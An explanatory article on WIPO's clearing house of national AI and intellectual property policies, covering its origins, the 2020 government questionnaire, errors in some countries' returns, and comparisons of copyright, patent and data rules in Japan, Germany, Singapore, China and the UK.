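# WIPO's Clearing House of National Policies on AI and Intellectual Property

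## What the clearing house is and why WIPO built it

The AI and IP Clearing House is an online collection of government documents about artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property (IP), the field of law that gives people rights over inventions, creative works, designs and brand names. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, opened it in 2020 and still runs it. The collection includes national AI strategies, laws, court decisions, instructions to patent examiners and rules on data. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Resources and Capacity Building*, the WIPO web page that introduces the collection, describes these documents as "the main government instruments of relevance to AI and IP".

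In a notice below that description, WIPO states that it posts the documents in the form and languages in which it receives them, and that the views in them are not necessarily its own or those of its member states. Readers therefore can't count on translations or a common format, and the presence of a document doesn't mean that WIPO endorses it. The wording is standard for WIPO. The same notice appears in *AI and IP Policy*, WIPO's page about its public consultations, above comments from companies, universities and individuals. Its reference to "views and opinions" suits those comments better than it suits statutes.

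WIPO dates from 1967 and has 193 member states, according to a profile by the Geneva Internet Platform. It runs international registration systems for patents and trademarks, administers treaties and hosts talks among governments. National parliaments, courts and patent offices make the law that the clearing house documents. WIPO's *Summary of Conversation* (2019) records that Francis Gurry, then Director General, reminded a meeting that year that everything in the organisation is subject to the control and guidance of member states, and that he called rule-making the prerogative of governments. In keeping with that position, WIPO invites governments to send documents to the clearing house, and they decide whether to do so.

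### The legal terms

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a person skilled in the field. The description must be detailed enough for such a person to reproduce the invention. This can be difficult for machine learning, because a system's behaviour depends on its training data as well as on the original algorithm.

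Examination guidelines are a patent office's instructions to its examiners for deciding whether an invention meets these tests. They matter for AI because countries treat software differently. WIPO's *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of the European Patent Convention, which excludes computer programs as such from patents, while United States law has no specific exclusion. The same AI program may therefore qualify for a patent in one place but not in another.

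Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea in an original literary or artistic work, but not the idea itself. A text and data mining exception in copyright law allows people to copy works for computer analysis, which can include AI training, without the owner's permission. WIPO's *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) left open whether unauthorised training on copyrighted works infringes copyright and, if it does, how existing mining exceptions would apply.

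Database rights protect collections of data. Copyright can cover the selection or arrangement of a collection if it shows intellectual creation, but not the data inside. Some jurisdictions, including the European Union, add a separate right for whoever invested in making the database. Lawyers call this a sui generis right, one created for a single kind of subject matter outside the existing categories of patent, copyright and trademark.

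### From a meeting to a website, 2019 to 2020

WIPO was interested in AI before it built the clearing house. According to its *Background Note* (2019), it consulted some member states on AI in September 2017, and a survey in the first half of 2018 found that more than 20 IP offices already used AI in their administration. In January 2019 it published a study of AI research since the 1950s, based on some 1.6 million scientific papers and over 340,000 patent applications. This work covered how offices used AI and what inventors tried to patent, but not what governments were doing about AI in their IP laws.

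That question came up at the first WIPO Conversation on IP and AI, a one-day public meeting in Geneva on 27 September 2019 with six panels and 24 panellists. In his opening remarks, Gurry said governments were writing AI into their economic strategies, adopting policies to support it (such as opening up government data for commercial use), and beginning to regulate it. He also gave a practical reason for them to watch one another's rules. AI systems and data cross borders, so technical compatibility will depend on regulatory compatibility. He warned that if regulation goes in "all sorts of directions", countries will end up in "a difficult position technically".

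Panellists gave examples. One panel heard that examination guidelines differed from country to country and that there was little coherence even between patent offices and their own national courts. Japan had new guidelines that treated machine learning as a technical field in itself. The European Patent Office had also issued guidelines, but a pending case on computer simulations could unsettle them. In copyright, most countries required a human author, while the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa, New Zealand and India treated whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. The patent panellists all agreed that more international convergence would help.

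At the close of the meeting, Gurry proposed a paper listing the questions that AI raises for IP. Anyone could comment on it, and it would be the basis for a more structured discussion. None of this was a decision to build a collection. WIPO had ruled out recommendations and proposals for action in its background note, and its summary of the day does not mention a clearing house.

The clearing house first appears in that paper, the draft issues paper of 13 December 2019, as the "IP and AI Strategy Clearing House". In one paragraph of the introduction, WIPO explained that governments were adopting AI strategies and regulatory measures increasingly often, that its member states had encouraged it to collate the main ones, and that a dedicated website would follow "shortly". WIPO did not name the states there or identify the occasion on which they had encouraged it. The demand may well have been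 real, since Gurry had also spoken in September of growing demand from member states for WIPO to engage with AI, but its extent is unclear from the public papers. WIPO's press release of the same day covered the consultation but did not mention the clearing house.

Early in 2020 WIPO sent member states its *Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2020), which had 16 questions on strategies, laws, court decisions, examination guidelines and data. Its stated aim was "taking stock" of the rules that applied in different countries and regions. WIPO said it would put a summary of the answers into a public resource "to facilitate information sharing". It also wanted the information to aid the second session of the Conversation, then planned for 11 and 12 May 2020.

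The session was postponed to July and moved online. In the meantime WIPO worked through more than 250 submissions on the draft and published a revised issues paper. It announced the publication on 29 May 2020, although Mondaq's *WIPO's Revised Paper on IP Policy and AI* dates the paper to 21 May, perhaps from the document itself. WIPO's *Revised issues paper on intellectual property policy and artificial intelligence* reported that, for the clearing house, the organisation "has issued a questionnaire and will publish a dedicated website shortly". WIPO had also said "shortly" in December, more than five months earlier. The May text changed the December plan to link to "these various resources" into a plan to link to "these various resources received", which indicates that the site would now be built from governments' answers.

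WIPO must have opened the website between the revised paper and August 2020. A blog post from that August, *WIPO: Policies adopted by the Member States concerning AI and IP*, describes a search tool that sorted documents by country and by ten policy types, the labels WIPO gave its entries. The post can be dated because it places the July session of the Conversation in the previous month.

WIPO updated its own copy of the revised paper in 2026 and changed the sentence about the clearing house to state that WIPO "has published a website resource". An editor's note at the front discloses the update and adds that the paper mainly reflects the position in 2020, but it does not list the changes. Someone who relied on this copy alone would conclude that the website already existed in May 2020, so the original wording is better evidence for the chronology.

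### Three strands of work, and what WIPO left aside

The clearing house is one of three strands of AI work that WIPO named in the revised paper. Another is AI in IP administration, which covers the software that offices use to handle applications, such as WIPO Translate for automated translation and WIPO Brand Image Search for comparing pictures. The third, IP policy, consists of the Conversation and the issues papers, in which WIPO collected questions about whether the law should change.

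The clearing house was for what governments had adopted or were preparing, while arguments about what the law ought to be, including those of companies and campaigners, went into the consultation. A separate WIPO index of AI initiatives in IP offices, which the Geneva Internet Platform lists alongside the clearing house, covers how patent offices use AI in their own work.

WIPO also tried to stay neutral in the policy strand. It did not change the draft paper's text where submissions took opposing views. The notice on the clearing house similarly lets WIPO publish one state's position without appearing to prefer it to another's.

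Many of those who commented on the draft raised ethics, technical standards and privacy. WIPO noted these questions but left them out of the revised paper, saying that its mandate covers only IP. It acknowledged that AI would need a coordinated approach and pointed to its cooperation with other UN bodies: UNESCO, which was starting on a global instrument on the ethics of AI, and the International Telecommunication Union, with its AI for Good initiative. WIPO had given another reason in its background note before the first Conversation: governments, international organisations and companies already held many meetings on AI in general.

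This boundary is hardest to maintain for data. In the draft paper, WIPO listed several bodies of law that may govern the same data, including privacy, defamation, competition and security, but considered only the aims behind IP: recognising authors and inventors, promoting innovation and securing fair competition. A hospital's patient records, for example, could raise a database question within WIPO's remit and a privacy question outside it.

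The absence of a privacy or AI safety law from the clearing house is therefore no evidence that a country lacks one. The collection does reach somewhat beyond IP, since the policy types in August 2020 included one for national AI strategies in general and another for strategies with an IP component. A strategy without an IP component could therefore still be included.

### A new name and a wider invitation

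WIPO has changed its description of the clearing house since 2020. On its policy page from autumn 2020, and again on a version from about 2021, WIPO called it the "AI and IP Strategy Clearing House" and described work that had just begun. An intermediate page from about 2025, WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, shows that the description changed in at least two steps.

| WIPO's page | Name of the collection | What WIPO does | Updates that WIPO asks states for |
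|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to about 2021 | AI and IP Strategy Clearing House | "has begun to collate" | Policies |
| About 2025 | AI and IP Clearing House | "continuously collates and publishes" | Policies |
| 2026 | AI and IP Clearing House | "continuously collates and publishes" | Policies, regulation and case law |

WIPO does not explain on these pages why it dropped "Strategy". The old name fit poorly from the start, since only three of the ten policy types in August 2020 concerned strategies. The others included court decisions, examination guidelines and database rights.

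The invitation to send regulation and case law mostly brings the wording into line with the clearing house's existing contents, rather than widening its scope. WIPO had already asked about legislation and court decisions in the 2020 questionnaire, and the first search tool had a label for each. The current text clarifies what states can report after their first answer. Until recently, WIPO asked them to report changes in their "policies", a word that an official could easily read as excluding a new judgment from a national court.

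"Continuously" is a stronger word than "begun" and describes a standing service rather than a project. However, this is WIPO's own description and gives no timetable, and the updates still depend on "the aid of the Member States", a phrase WIPO has kept in every version. The Geneva Internet Platform uses both the old and new names in a single profile, and WIPO itself kept the old one, "IP and AI Strategy Clearing House", in the copy of the issues paper that it updated in 2026, so material about the collection may appear under either name.

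## How countries' information is collected and sorted

Governments supplied the first information for the clearing house by email. WIPO asked each member state to complete and return the questionnaire, "including null responses", meaning answers stating that the country has nothing on a subject. These answers are useful because they distinguish countries that have no rule from countries that didn't reply.

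Eight of the 16 questions have tick boxes, usually "No", "Yes", "Draft/proposed only" and "Do not know". The other eight ask for details such as a name, a short description, a year and a web address. The form also asks who completed it, but WIPO promised not to publish personal contact details.

### The 16 questions

In questions 1–3, the government states whether it has a national or regional AI strategy and whether that strategy considers IP. It then describes the strategy, names the organisation responsible and explains any connection with IP.

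**Legislation (4–5).** WIPO asks for measures in the country's IP framework that were "specifically enacted for AI", and gives the example of a change to copyright law for computer-generated works. This wording is strict, so a government whose older patent law already covers AI inventions should answer "No". It is less clear whether text and data mining exceptions count, since a parliament may have passed one for research in general. The questionnaire doesn't mention them, so officials had to decide for themselves.

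**Case law (6–7).** The test here is looser, as a court decision only has to be "relevant to AI and IP".

**Examination guidelines (8–9).** WIPO asks whether the IP office has amended its guidelines and procedures because of AI-related inventions or works. An office that examines AI inventions under its existing guidelines would have to answer "No", even if those guidelines work well for AI.

**Database rights (10–11) and rights in data (12–13).** Questions 10 and 11 are about legislation on database rights, which cover collections of information. Questions 12 and 13 are about whether the country recognises "any rights or ownership in data", meaning the information itself. The form puts both pairs under "Data rights", and at least two governments, Bulgaria and Brunei, gave much the same answer to both.

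Questions 14 and 15, on **data strategy**, ask whether the AI strategy or any other strategy addresses data and the creation of a sui generis right for data or databases.

**Other processes (16).** The last question collects everything else, such as public consultations, policy guidance and working groups.

### How the questions match the policy types

The questions closely match the ten policy types listed in the August 2020 blog post about WIPO's search tool. The matches in this table are inferred from the wording of the questions and labels, and WIPO did not supply them.

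| Questions | Subject | Closest policy types |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | AI strategy | National or regional AI strategy; National or regional AI strategy with IP component |
| 4–5 | Legislation | IP legislative measures adapted for AI |
| 6–7 | Case law | Case law for AI and IP |
| 8–9 | Examination guidelines | Examination guidelines and procedures for AI |
| 10–11 | Database rights | Database rights |
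| 12–13 | Rights in data | Data rights; Data ownership |
| 14–15 | Data strategy | National or regional AI or other strategy with data rights component |
| 16 | Other processes | Other AI and IP processes and information |

The match between questions and labels is least certain for rights in data, where one pair of questions corresponds to two labels. A law cited in response to those questions could be filed under "Data rights", "Data ownership" or both. The label for legislation is also broader than the corresponding question, because it includes laws "adapted" for AI, while the question covers only laws "specifically enacted" for it.

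The questionnaire distinguishes drafts from adopted measures, but none of the ten types does. A search could therefore return both proposed and final strategies, and the user would have to open the documents to tell them apart.

Capacity building, such as training people to develop or use AI, has no policy type of its own. WIPO mentions it in the questionnaire's introduction but asks no questions about it. Such measures appear within strategies. If a government reports them separately, they would fit best under "Other AI and IP processes and information".

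WIPO doesn't explain who assigns the policy types, either in the questionnaire or on its pages introducing the clearing house. Its staff may have checked each document before choosing a label, or they may have followed the question under which the government had listed it. In the second case, some labels could be wrong, because some governments listed documents under the wrong question.

### Which countries answered

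WIPO's *Submissions Received on the Draft Issues Paper on IP Policy and AI* web page links to files from 44 countries. Its heading is misleading because files such as those from Korea, Brazil, Brunei, Bulgaria and Pakistan are completed questionnaires rather than comments on the draft paper. The Korean file's web address places it under the call for comments, which may explain the mix-up.

| Region | Number | Countries listed |
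|---|---|---|
| Europe | 23 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Russian Federation, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | 11 | Australia, Brunei, China, Japan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Republic of Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Uzbekistan, Viet Nam |
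| Americas | 4 | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico |
| Middle East and Turkey | 3 | Bahrain, Jordan, Turkey |
| Africa | 3 | Burundi, Morocco, Sao Tome and Principe |

These 44 countries make up less than a quarter of WIPO's 193 member states, and more than half of the 44 are European. They include 17 of the European Union's 27 members, but Africa and Latin America are not well represented. WIPO marks 13 of the files as not in English.

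The United States, India, South Africa, Ireland and New Zealand are missing from the list. Their absence leaves a particular gap in the answers on legislation. WIPO used a law on computer-generated works as its example in question 4, but the United Kingdom is the only country on the list out of the five that the 2019 panel had named as having such laws.

Some countries that are not on the list still contributed to WIPO's work on AI by commenting on its draft issues paper. IPWatchdog reported in February 2020 that 22 member states had commented, including the United States, whose comment came from the office of the Register of Copyrights. WIPO keeps these comments in a separate database, along with submissions from companies, associations and individuals. The database now has 264 records and includes comments from 23 member states. Six of those states are not on the list of 44: Colombia, Ecuador,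 Ireland, Moldova, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

The two sets are easy to confuse because the page listing the 44 countries also gives the consultation's figure of "more than 250 submissions". The consultation's 264 records aren't a count of contributors, since some submissions have a separate record for each language, and Morocco has four records.

Both the list of 44 and the comments database contain small filing errors. On the list, the text beside Spain's file reads "Slovakia". In the database, WIPO filed an English document titled "Chile" under Colombia. The document may be a translation of Colombia's own comment, which appears separately in Spanish, but anyone filtering by country would take it for a mistitled Colombian document, or miss it when looking for Chile.

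The figure of 44 covers only the 2020 returns. The clearing house may include a different number of countries today, because WIPO has invited updates since then and governments that never completed the questionnaire could have sent documents later. WIPO does not give a current number of countries or entries on its page introducing the collection, nor did it in an older version of the page.

### Korea's return

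The Republic of Korea's response (2020) is one of the easier ones to follow because its ticks are clearly visible. Korea answered "Yes" to three of the eight tick-box questions, "No" to two and "Do not know" to three.

Korea's government answered "Yes" to both strategy questions and described its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of December 2019. The strategy has three aims: building an AI ecosystem, using AI throughout the economy and government, and developing "human-centered" AI. It also includes AI education for citizens, which is a form of capacity building even though it appears in a strategy entry. On IP, Korea mentioned only the AI patent system, data and the analysis of AI patents. This justifies the tick but gives little idea of what the government planned to do.

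For both legislation and case law, Korea ticked "Do not know" and left the details blank. These answers show that whoever completed the form could not say whether Korea had relevant laws or court decisions, so a reader can't count them as "No".

The answer on examination guidelines is much more detailed. In March 2019 Korea amended its criteria for computer-related inventions to specify that they also apply to AI-related inventions. In October 2019 it added example decisions on whether AI-related inventions meet the tests for a patent, such as novelty. It planned further examples and criteria for 2020.

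Korea also said that "AI-related inventions or works" needed a definition, and limited its own answer to inventions that use AI, not inventions created by AI. Its answer would therefore cover a medical scanner containing an image-recognition model but not a chemical compound that an AI system invented by itself, although WIPO's question could cover both. Another government might have answered "Yes" based on rules for AI-created inventions, and the two answers would then look alike but concern different subjects.

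WIPO later separated "AI-generated" outputs, produced without human intervention, from "AI-assisted" outputs, produced with material human involvement, in its revised issues paper. It noted that many commenters had asked for agreed definitions. The questionnaire predated these definitions, and even they don't fully match Korea's distinction, because they describe how an invention was made, not whether it uses AI as one of its parts.

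On data, Korea answered "No" to both database rights and rights or ownership in data, and "Do not know" on whether any strategy considered a new right. Under question 16, it reported that the Presidential Council on Intellectual Property would set up a special committee on AI and IP.

The "No" on database rights is wrong on any ordinary reading of the question. The Korean Copyright Act has a chapter on the protection of database producers. According to the Korea Copyright Commission's *Copyright law*, repeatedly or systematically copying small parts of a database can count as copying a considerable part of it, if this conflicts with normal use of the database or unduly harms the producer's interests. A guide from the Commission calls this protection a "Sui Generis Right of Database Producers", using the same term as WIPO's questionnaire.

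The protection was also not new. WIPO Lex, WIPO's database of national IP laws, has a version of the Act with amendments up to 2006 that already lists the rights of database makers. WIPO therefore had evidence against Korea's answer when it posted the return.

Korea's "No" on rights in data is easier to defend. The chapter on databases states that protection does not extend to the materials in a database, so a producer can have rights in the database without owning the individual facts. The official may have had this distinction in mind for both questions. Or someone at the patent office may have completed the form, which would fit the detailed answer on patent examination and the gaps on copyright. The posted form doesn't name the office that prepared it.

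### Brazil's return

By contrast, Brazil's submission, also posted by WIPO, contains plenty of documents, but many don't answer the questions they're listed under.

On the question about AI strategy, Brazil ticked "Draft/proposed only" and explained that its Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovations and Communications was preparing a strategy for publication by the end of 2020. A public consultation had received more than 900 contributions. Brazil also ticked "Yes" on whether the strategy considered IP, but in its comments under legislation it mentioned only a "possibility and opportunity" to include proposals on IP.

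Brazil ticked both "No" and "Do not know" for legislation itself. In the explanation below these answers, Brazil wrote that no such measure existed yet, which supports "No", and then cited the general industrial property law of 1996.

Brazil answered "Yes" on case law but listed four statutes instead of court decisions: a 2014 law on internet use, the 1998 copyright law, the 1996 industrial property law and the 1970 law that created the National Institute of Industrial Property (INPI), Brazil's patent and trademark office. The official may have taken "case law" to mean any applicable law. The return therefore doesn't show whether Brazil had any relevant judgments in 2020.

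The "Yes" on examination guidelines is equally unsupported. Brazil linked to three news items on INPI's website:

- INPI was working with CAS, an American provider of chemical information, to use AI in patent examination.
- INPI had put the protection of inventions arising from the use of AI up for debate.
- An event had discussed new technologies and IP in the judiciary.

The first item is about examiners using AI as a tool, but WIPO had asked about the rules for examining AI inventions. It would belong in WIPO's *Index of AI initiatives in IP offices*, where Brazil's entry describes a neural network that INPI was developing in early 2018 to sort patent applications among its technical divisions. The second item is closer to the question, but it describes a debate about inventions rather than an amendment to guidelines.

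### What these answers do to a search

If WIPO assigned policy types according to the question each government had answered, a search for Brazil under "Case law for AI and IP" would return statutes, and a search under "Examination guidelines and procedures for AI" would return news. A user who opened the documents would notice the mistake, but someone who only counted results would record Brazil as having both AI case law and amended guidelines.

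Korea's mistake is harder to detect because a search for Korea under "Database rights" would find nothing, leaving the user no document that could reveal the error. The user also could not tell from the empty result whether the government had answered "No", ticked "Do not know" or never replied. The governments' returns record these differences, but a collection of documents has no obvious place to file a "No".

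Other governments interpreted the data questions very broadly. The response from Brunei that WIPO posted lists the Computer Misuse Act, the Official Secrets Act and a government security manual under database rights, alongside the Copyright Order. Laws on secrecy and unauthorised access can restrict who sees a database, but they don't normally give its maker an IP right. A reader comparing countries by the "Database rights" label could therefore conclude that Brunei has more legislation on the subject than Korea, which has a dedicated chapter on it.

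Another problem is that the tick marks are missing from the text of the PDF returns from Bulgaria, Brunei and Pakistan, so software that reads this text finds every box empty. The documents these governments cited don't reliably show which boxes they ticked. For example, on rights in data, the copy of Bulgaria's return posted by WIPO cites an article of the country's copyright law titled "Exclusions", which could equally explain a "No" or support a "Yes".

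Pakistan's response is even more ambiguous. The only substantive answer in the text of WIPO's file is a provision of the Copyright Ordinance of 1962, and it is unclear which question the provision answers. The provision gives copyright in a compilation but not in the data it contains, so it would support a "Yes" on protection for databases and a "No" on ownership of data.

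## What the answers show about national differences

Japan, Germany and Singapore each answered all eight tick-box questions and explained most of their choices, so a reader can check their ticks against the laws they describe. China also explained its position, using the Chinese version of WIPO's questionnaire (*关于人工智能政策的调查问卷*), but the text of its file contains no tick marks, so its column in the table summarizes what it wrote.

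| Subject | Japan | Germany | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy that considers IP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Describes one |
| IP provisions enacted specifically for AI | Yes | No | Draft | Calls existing law basically sufficient |
| Case law on AI and IP | Do not know | No | No | Describes a patent dispute |
| Examination guidelines amended for AI | Yes | No | Yes | Describes a new section |
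| Database rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | A slash only |
| Rights or ownership in data | No | No | Yes | Cites one article |
| Strategy considers data and a new right in it | Yes | No | Yes | A slash only |

Some of these differences come from the law, and others come from the way an official read the question.

### IP in AI strategies

In its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI, China's State Council called for stronger IP protection and closer links between innovation, patents and technical standards. It also called for a public pool of AI patents to promote the use and spread of new technology. In a patent pool, owners make their patents available together, usually on common terms. None of the other three governments mentioned sharing patents. China did not specify in its answer who would contribute to the pool or whether users would pay.

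Germany adopted its AI strategy in November 2018. In the file WIPO posted, the federal government mentioned support for universities, public research institutions and smaller companies filing patents. This support helps them use the existing system without changing the law.

Singapore's November 2019 strategy included IP advice for businesses, reviews of IP law and a fast track for AI patents, which the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) had launched that April. In the response posted by WIPO, the section on strategies describes a fast track that "grants an AI patent in 6 months", while the section on examination guidelines describes a process that takes "as fast as 6 months", subject to terms and conditions. The second description is safer to cite. Inventions on the fast track get a quicker decision but have to pass the same tests as other inventions.

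According to Japan's response on WIPO's site, its *AI Strategy 2019* committed the government to identifying problems in AI research, including the handling of IP, and to examining IP systems that would take advantage of Japan's strengths. A government committee was also discussing how to enforce patents on AI-related technology.

That review has no clear end. In a 2026 policy text, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) still listed the handling of training data and the relationship between AI output and copyright, patents, designs and trademarks as emerging problems. But the review has produced some concrete plans. *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported that the year's plan set up work on a transparency code for generative AI, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights.

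The Chinese, German and Singaporean measures were programmes, which a government can rename or drop without passing a law. Anyone citing them from the 2020 returns should first check that they still exist.

### Copyright and training data

The answers in the table differ most on legislation, where Japan answered "Yes", Germany "No" and Singapore "Draft". Yet Japan and Germany had both introduced copyright exceptions in 2018 that allow some copying for machine learning.

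Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. For example, someone who runs a novel through software to find patterns in word use is not enjoying it in this sense, as someone reading it for pleasure would be. According to Japan's response, the article covers collecting data for machine learning and providing the data to third parties.

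The return leaves out an important limit: the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work, its purpose and how it is used. Slides from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁), *文化審議会著作権分科会法制度小委員会における議論の状況について* (2023), refer to one example the agency had already given, databases of works meant for data analysis. They list other cases as questions for discussion, such as training on pirated copies and bypassing technical measures that block copying for training. They also suggest that fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) to reproduce that material may involve a purpose of enjoyment.

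The agency's advisory council, 文化審議会, later set out its views in *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024). These views are not legally binding, and the council planned to revisit them as court decisions accumulated. Japan's "Yes" is correct, but its explanation makes the exception look more generous and more settled than it is.

Germany's exception was much narrower. Section 60d of its Copyright Act allowed text and data mining for non-commercial scientific purposes from 1 March 2018, so a company could not rely on it to train a commercial product. Germany ticked "No" because it had enacted nothing specifically for AI, but it still described Section 60d, explaining that text and data mining is a basis for machine learning. It also planned a wider exception to comply with a European Union (EU) directive, which member states had to transpose by 7 June 2021.

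Singapore had only proposed an exception, in a copyright review published in January 2019. It would cover data analysis for both commercial and non-commercial purposes. Users would need lawful access to the works, for example through a paid subscription, and could not pass copies to people without such access. Rights holders would be allowed to take measures to keep their networks secure and stable.

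The main legal difference in 2020 was who could copy. Japan's exception depended on the purpose of the use and was open to companies, Germany's was limited to non-commercial research, and Singapore's was not yet in force. Whether a country answered "Yes" or "No" depended mostly on how its officials read the question. Japan described its amendments as serving the "Internet of Things" and big data as well as AI, so a stricter official might have ticked "No". A more generous German official could have ticked "Yes" because of Section 60d.

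China's answer on legislation covers patents, trademarks and the layout designs of computer chips, but not copyright, so China can't be placed in this comparison. The omission isn't evidence of what Chinese copyright law allowed.

Germany and Singapore changed their laws the following year. Germany's general exception took effect in June 2021 as Section 44b, although it was numbered Section 44a in Germany's submission. It lets companies as well as researchers mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Singapore put its exception for computational data analysis into Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021.

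It is less certain how far such exceptions cover generative AI. Mondaq's *EU policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative artificial intelligence and copyright* describes a later survey of member states by the Council of the EU. In its summary, the Council highlighted a need for clarity on whether the mining exception applies.

#### Japan's code of 2026

Japan has kept Article 30-4 and added a voluntary code. The National Diet Library's *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026) records the code's publication on 25 August 2026. According to the English translation, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, the code draws on the "spirit" of Japan's AI law. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* states that this law came fully into force on 1 September 2025.

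The code has three principles:

- Companies publish an outline of their models, training data, web crawlers and measures to protect IP.
- Rights holders who have started or are preparing legal proceedings can ask whether particular web addresses were in the training data.
- Users who notice that an AI output resembles someone else's work can ask a similar question.

A company that accepts the code must follow each principle or explain why it doesn't. The government publishes a list of filings but does not review them.

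*生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed on the first day, 26 October 2026. Google complied with the first principle but declined to answer questions about individual addresses, arguing that its models do not store them and that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a given page. ABEJA, a Japanese company, also declined, but SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, agreed to answer within a range it considers reasonable. A rights holder's chance of getting an answer therefore depends on which company trained the model.

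Japan is also preparing penalties under its AI law. The outline described in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. This reform is separate from the copyright code, which remains voluntary.

#### The United Kingdom's change of course

The United Kingdom considered an exception but then backed away from it. In December 2024 its government opened a consultation on four options: no change, compulsory licensing in all cases, a broad data mining exception, or a broad exception with an opt-out for rights holders. The government preferred the last option, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Creative industries argued that opting out would be impractical, while some AI companies and researchers objected that other countries had looser rules.

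In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, the UK Government announced that it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out. It did not choose another option, but promised to gather more evidence and to leave copyright law unchanged until it was confident that a reform would meet its aims. It also proposed removing the protection for works that a computer generates without a human author, so the United Kingdom may repeal the kind of law that WIPO gave as its example in the questionnaire.

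Little had changed by the autumn. In August the government responded to Phelan's petition, in *Protect creators' rights*, by committing to look at best practice on the transparency of training data. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government "has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". She also asked which minister was responsible. The picture agency Getty Images took its case against Stability AI, a maker of image generators, to the Court of Appeal after losing on copyright in the High Court. Pinsent Masons titled its commentary *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

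The answer "Draft/proposed only" is a poor predictor of whether a proposal will become law. Singapore gave that answer in 2020, and its proposal was enacted. The United Kingdom could have given the same answer if WIPO had repeated its questionnaire in early 2025, but its proposal did not become law.

### Patents

Japan, Singapore and China had all revised their examination guidelines by the end of 2019. The Japan Patent Office rewrote the software chapter of its handbook in 2018 to set out its basic policy on AI-related inventions, and published worked examples in 2017 and 2019. The Intellectual Property Office of Singapore revised its guidelines on patentable subject matter in April 2019. The Singapore office treats an algorithm on its own as a mathematical method, which is not patentable, but may accept a claim that uses the algorithm to solve a functional problem.

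In December 2019, China added a section on inventions that include algorithms or business methods, covering patentable subject matter, obviousness and how to draft applications. China was the only one of the four to describe a court case. A Shanghai company had claimed that Apple's voice assistant Siri infringed its patent on a chatbot system, and the courts had to decide whether describing software as a set of "functional modules" disclosed enough about how it worked. The case was before the Supreme People's Court for retrial when China replied.

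Germany's "No" is accurate, since WIPO asked about the country's own IP office. However, inventors can also obtain protection in Germany through the European Patent Office, which has guidelines on AI. These appear in the JPO's comparison of five large patent offices, *AI 関連発明に関する審査実務* (2023). A company that saw only Germany's answer might wrongly conclude that there was no written guidance on patenting an AI invention there.

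Japan and China have since added more detail. The JPO published further AI examples in 2024. China's revised guidelines of 2023 have ten worked examples on subject matter, of which six qualify and four do not.

At the end of 2024 China's patent office also issued trial guidelines specifically for AI. A law firm's summary, *Outline of Patent Applications for AI-related Inventions in China*, describes a two-step test for patentable subject matter. First, the claim must contain more than abstract mathematics. A method of training a general neural network with a better loss function (the formula that measures its errors) fails, but it can pass if the claim specifies that an AI chip runs the method or that the network classifies images. Second, the invention must solve a technical problem by using natural laws. Predicting food safety risks from data on ingredients and toxic substances qualifies,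 but predicting a region's prosperity from economic data and electricity use does not, because economic laws govern that relationship.

The guidelines also confirm that only human beings can be inventors, a point that the December 2019 section, as China described it in its submission, did not address.

### Data

Countries that gave the same answer on database rights can have different laws. Japan, Germany and Singapore all answered "Yes", and all three protect original databases through copyright. Germany also has the EU's sui generis right, which gives the maker of a database the exclusive right to copy and distribute all or a substantial part of it if obtaining, checking or presenting the contents took a substantial investment.

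Japan chose to regulate conduct through its Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which since 2018 has allowed companies to seek injunctions and damages when someone wrongfully acquires, uses or discloses "protected data". The Act protects only data that the holder has accumulated in a significant amount, manages electronically and supplies on a limited basis. Japan stressed in its response that this does "NOT grant an exclusive right". A database open to everyone on the web would probably fail the last condition, but it could still qualify for Germany's database right if its maker had invested enough.

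Singapore described no equivalent of either system. It added that a patent may protect the software behind a database, but not the collection of data itself.

The answers on ownership differ because the governments read the question differently. Japan and Germany said they recognise no rights or ownership in data, and Germany explained that no exclusive right in data exists there. Singapore answered "Yes" and cited mainly its Personal Data Protection Act, which governs how organisations collect, use and disclose information about people. For other data it relied on the law of confidence and on statutes such as the Official Secrets Act. Germany and Japan also have privacy laws but did not count them. If they had read the question as Singapore did, they could have answered "Yes" too.

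China cited Article 127 of its General Provisions of the Civil Law, which requires people to follow any other laws that protect data or virtual property. China called the article a provision of principle, which is fair because it creates no right by itself.

The question on data strategy asked about both data in general and a new right in data, and its ticked answers were the least reliable. Japan and Singapore ticked "Yes" because their strategies discussed data, but wrote that those strategies did not deal with creating such a right. Germany ticked "No", although it was consulting the public on a national data strategy at the time. None of the three reported a plan for a new right in data.

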